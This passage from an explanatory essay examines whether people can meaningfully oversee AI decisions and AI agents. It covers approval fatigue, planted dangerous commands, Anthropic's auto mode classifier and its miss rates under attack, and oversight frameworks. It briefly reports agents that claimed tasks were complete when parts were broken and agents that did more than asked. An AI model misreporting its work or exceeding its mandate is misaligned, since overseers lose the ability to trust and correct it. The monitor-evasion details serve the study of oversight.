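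Planting many errors may likewise make a bank's officers more willing to object. If the system has a 1% error rate, planting even two errors a day among 50 files would make wrong outputs about five times as common. If the bank stopped planting errors after the test, both the catch rate and the false override rate might fall. The bank should either keep planting errors at the same rate or treat its figures as describing test conditions only.

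Planting test cases is not a sure way to keep reviewers alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting test cases did not improve detection over having each scan read twice.

### What an override rate can show

Override rates don't show whether review reduces errors, though a bank might prefer to track them because software records them automatically and nobody needs to know the right answers. Maria overrides 485 of the original system's 10,000 decisions, 200 rightly and 285 wrongly. Her override rate of 4.9% almost matches the system's error rate of 5%, while Jonas overrides only 295 decisions, or 3%. A regulator who expected the override rate to match the error rate would prefer Maria, even though her review adds 85 errors. An officer who overrode 500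 decisions at random would match the error rate exactly and leave about 950 errors.

Extreme override rates are more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. This inference requires enough cases. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer has about a 37% chance of finding nothing to correct in 100 files, but almost no chance in 1,000. The paper recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate and tracking how many deliberately planted errors the reviewer catches.

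A manager who sets a target for overrides will probably get more of them, but not necessarily better judgement. It would be more useful to have someone re-examine a random sample of the officer's overrides and confirmations, because the errors she missed are among the confirmations.

*Flow-by-Flow* explains that the bank might otherwise not notice a problem because it sees only the errors its reviewers detect. Suppose the number of applications doubles to 20,000, the bank hires nobody, and the officers' catch rate falls from 40% to 25%. With a 5% error rate, recorded errors rise from 200 to 250, while missed errors rise from 300 to 750. A manager who looked only at the records might conclude that the system had improved.

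### What to do about a weak overseer

Suppose tests show that all the bank's officers perform like Maria. The regulator could require more human review, require a different kind of review, let the bank stop reviewing, or ban the system.

Review could be increased by having three officers judge each file separately. If any one of them could overturn a decision, they would catch 78% of the original system's errors but wrongly overturn almost 9% of its correct decisions, leaving 938 errors in total. If at least two had to agree, they would catch only 35% of the original errors, fewer than Maria does alone, but they would wrongly overturn less than 0.3% of correct decisions, leaving only 349 errors in total. The rule for combining their judgements therefore matters as much as the number of officers.

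These figures assume that mistakes are independent, which is as unlikely here as it is when two officers check the same face match. A majority vote can also be the wrong choice when missed errors are the main danger. In the student experiment, majority votes of seven missed more of the rarest cancerous cells than single students did, because the average student already missed more than half of them.

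If officers lack the information to spot an error, adding more officers will not help. The regulator should instead require another kind of oversight, such as the monitoring across many patients that Schlicker and colleagues recommend. Baum and Laux also describe "anticipatory" oversight, in which a person limits what the system may do before it runs and revises the limits after seeing how it behaves. For example, the bank could bar its system from counting missed payments unless the account number matches the applicant's. That limit would have protected the applicant who was refused because of another customer's missed payments, even if no officer had opened her file.

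Whether the bank may drop review, or use the system at all, depends on how much risk remains and what would happen otherwise. Baum and Laux warn that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", so somebody has to choose a limit and defend it. One benchmark is the bank's error rate before it bought the system. If its officers used to make 700 errors in 10,000 decisions, the original system is an improvement even with no review. If they made 300, the bank would make fewer errors by going back to deciding without the system, even if Jonas could review every file. Checking only whether Jonas's review improves on the system alone would miss this difference, because it does so in both cases.

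Green's demand for evidence in advance makes most sense where the existing method works tolerably well. It is harsher where there is no existing method. For example, a hospital with no radiologist at night might serve patients better by having an imperfect AI system read scans than by leaving the scans unread until morning.

The stakes should determine how much proof a regulator demands before allowing a system and how much it can gather afterwards. If mistakes are mild and reversible, the regulator can allow the system under close review and relax that review as evidence accumulates, as Utah is doing with acne prescriptions. If a false face match could put an innocent person in a cell, the regulator should wait for proof, since the police can usually continue with ordinary detective work in the meantime.

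## Whether people can oversee AI agents that act faster than they can check

A loan officer who reviews one recommendation at a time can compare it with the applicant's file. An AI agent, which carries out many steps by itself towards a goal, gives the officer much more to check. An agent handling a whole application might download the applicant's statements, email her employer, correct her address in a database, estimate what she can afford and send the letter. Any of these steps can go wrong, and some take effect before the officer sees a result.

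The agent may stop dozens of times to request permission. It also leaves a record of its steps, which can be too long to read. If the officer reads the agent's summary instead, she is relying on an account written by the system she is supposed to check.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise an agent that uses a web browser. One participant, who was ordering food, believed the agent's log when it listed three items in the basket, although the basket held only two. When participants had the agent compare the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, ten of 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it but were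 not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. These groups are small, but the last result is a reason not to judge a display by how sure it makes people feel.

### Ten hours of approvals a day

Suppose the officer receives 200 approval requests a day and needs three minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take ten hours. If she has two hours, she can spend 36 seconds on each request, or check 40 properly and approve the other 160 without checking them. A rule that she must approve every action therefore ensures shallow review, however conscientious she is.

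Two hundred decisions a day is realistic for some jobs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that its coding agent's prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions every day. A developer needs less than three minutes to check a command that lists the files in a folder, but more than that to check one that runs a script they have never read.

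People may also stop checking before they run out of time. Approval fatigue means that people check less carefully as they are asked to approve more actions. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they seem to engage more with a plan than with a single command. They may reject many plans because they want something different, not because they have found a mistake.

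Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured more directly whether people check an agent's requests. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

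Anthropic sells the automated check it compared with these testers, who had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but it may also reflect that people who get through 50 requests tend to be those who click quickly. Even so, the testers' catch rate of 13.6% is lower than any in the medical experiments, and they did not need specialist knowledge to see that the command was dangerous.

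Requests for approval can also drive people to switch oversight off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to proceed without asking.

### Checking code that an agent wrote

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code that agents produce, and 41% often found that an agent had reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. When asked about seven kinds of action, such as reading files that contain passwords, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was only slightly lower, at 61%, among developers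 who carefully reviewed the agent's code. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of other developers). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. It does not show that awareness causes less careful review, but it gives lawmakers little reason to expect that awareness will make people more careful. All these figures are self-reported. The researchers also discarded nearly two thirds of the responses, many because people had finished suspiciously fast.

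*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills used an agent to write six short functions. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%, even though the instructions had explained that the tests covered only basic functionality. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

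The developers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. At 10.8 minutes each, a developer who did nothing else could handle about 44 short functions in an eight-hour day, far fewer than an agent can write.

Professionals seem to take similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests save time if they cover what matters, but when an agent writes both the code and the tests, a developer who reads neither has no independent evidence that the code is correct.

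A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so more data could easily change it. If further studies confirm it, an employer who plants errors to keep reviewers alert would have to plant them often.

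### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the way companies design agents. These companies measure success by speed, accuracy and the amount of work done, and treat oversight as a separate matter. A user must pursue her own goal while granting permissions, judging each step and foreseeing its consequences. The information she needs arrives quickly and in large amounts, scattered across plans, tool calls and intermediate results. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives this some support. Most of the developers surveyed agreed that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

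Mitchell and colleagues also make the bolder claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they argue that people who hand over work lose the skill to judge it. They cite research on fading skills and weaker critical thinking among people who use automation, developers' complaints about the tedium of supervising agents, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But the essay study did not test oversight, and the developers' complaints do not show that their skills declined. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and compare how many errors they catch at the start and at the end.

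They also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. This hypothesis is plausible, but they don't claim to have measured the effect.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The experiment on hidden defects offers them some support. Participants with more experience of agents fixed no more defects than the others, but better programmers did. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. If skill at the underlying task helps people catch errors, they would catch fewer if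 they lost that skill. People can evidently improve, though, since participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of that rise.

Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations are separate from this evidence. They recommend that developers of agents make users record their own view before seeing the agent's, group related actions so that a user can review them together, and reserve approval for actions that need human judgement. They also recommend that employers schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the task without AI, and stop rewarding output alone. Employers should also plant known errors, they say, and watch for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace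 surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

They have not tested these measures as a package, and trials that made people judge first have had mixed results. Most measures also take time. An officer who already needs ten hours for her approvals cannot fit in breaks and unaided practice unless the bank reduces the number of requests.

### Fewer requests for approval

Under a Singapore government framework, the regulator IMDA wants organisations that use agents to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit the oversight regularly. If only 20 of the officer's 200 requests were that significant, she could spend three minutes on each in an hour. Dangerous actions would also make up a larger share of what she saw, which should help, because people miss fewer errors when errors are common.

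This response fits the AI Act's general duty to match oversight to the risk. It also suits people who think applicants are owed human judgement, provided that the officer spends time on the refusal rather than on the database queries before it.

Someone has to decide beforehand which actions are dangerous, and this may not be clear from the wording of a command. In 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files, users had approved requests that gave them too little information. One typical command looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the script contains. An irreversible action can also be based on an earlier, reversible mistake. If the agent attaches another customer's missed payments to the file at step four, an officer who sees only the refusal letter at step 18 is unlikely to notice the error.

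Approving a plan at the start is another way to reduce the number of requests. People do seem to read plans, but the agent may depart from the plan if it runs into a problem. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers sometimes treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

### Limiting the agent or slowing it down

The bank could give its agent read-only access to customer records and no ability to send letters. These limits work even when nobody is paying attention. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists restrictions on agents' autonomy and access to tools and data among the measures organisations should take before deploying an agent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that the more control people give up, the greater the risk to them.

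Limits on AI agents fit the view that institutions should answer for AI, because the organisation sets the limits and an outsider can inspect them. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, would divide the duty, with the companies that build agents providing usable controls and the organisations that deploy them giving overseers time, authority and access to records.

Tight limits also make an agent less useful, and engineers have to revise them whenever it needs a new tool. They don't prevent every mistake either, since an agent with permission to edit customer records can edit the wrong one. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions.

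Slowing the agent to the officer's pace would give her time to check everything. With two hours a day for approvals, she could handle 40 actions, so a job of 200 would take five days. Passi and Singh point out that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action, and they prefer deliberate friction at chosen points. People who believe in a right to human judgement have the best reason to accept the delay, at least for decisions about a person's benefits or liberty. But a slower agent would still send the officer mostly harmless requests, and her attention could still drift.

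### Sampling and automated checks

An auditor who reads a random 20 of the day's 200 actions also needs only an hour. Sampling appeals to people who would drop review where the machine does better alone. As in lending, though, it works better for recurring errors than for a single disaster, such as a deleted database. Auditors also need records, and only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

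Software can check every action before it takes effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of granting approval and finds a trade-off between reducing user fatigue and maintaining security. A button that always allows a type of command reduces how often the user must review requests, but it lets the agent do more without the user seeing it. Screening actions by risk is the only design the paper lists that is expected to combine low fatigue with high security.

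Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, works on a similar principle. A language model compares an agent's riskier actions with what the user requested and blocks those that look dangerous or unauthorised. The engineers withhold the agent's explanations from this model so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

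Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to its testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real work and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. At those rates, if an agent took 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, the software would block about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. At three minutes each, a person could review those 48 in under two and a half hours, while reviewing all 10,000 would take 500 hours.

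Walter's demand for tests supports this arrangement over routine human approval, as does the view that machines should do the reviewing where they do it better. But Anthropic itself advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

Nobody would check the two dangerous actions that the software let through. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands in the experiment. Adding an inattentive person would barely help, because the testers blocked six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

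An attentive user might do better than the software. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The user knows whether she meant "clean up" to include deleting a colleague's work, but the software would have to ask her, and every question adds to the number of requests she must answer.

The checking software also has to be checked. Its 17% miss rate was measured on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Another language model could review its decisions but might make the same mistakes. Outsiders can test it, as the safety company Apollo Research did with simulated attacks, including some that Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic strengthened the software, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Such tests cover only attacks somebody thought of, so people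 still need to read a sample of the actions the software allowed in ordinary use.

The company that supplies the checker is better placed to organise this than a user who left the default setting on. The user did not choose how cautious the software should be and never saw the actions it approved. If the law held her responsible for those actions, she would become what Passi and Singh, borrowing Elish's phrase, call a "moral crumple zone".
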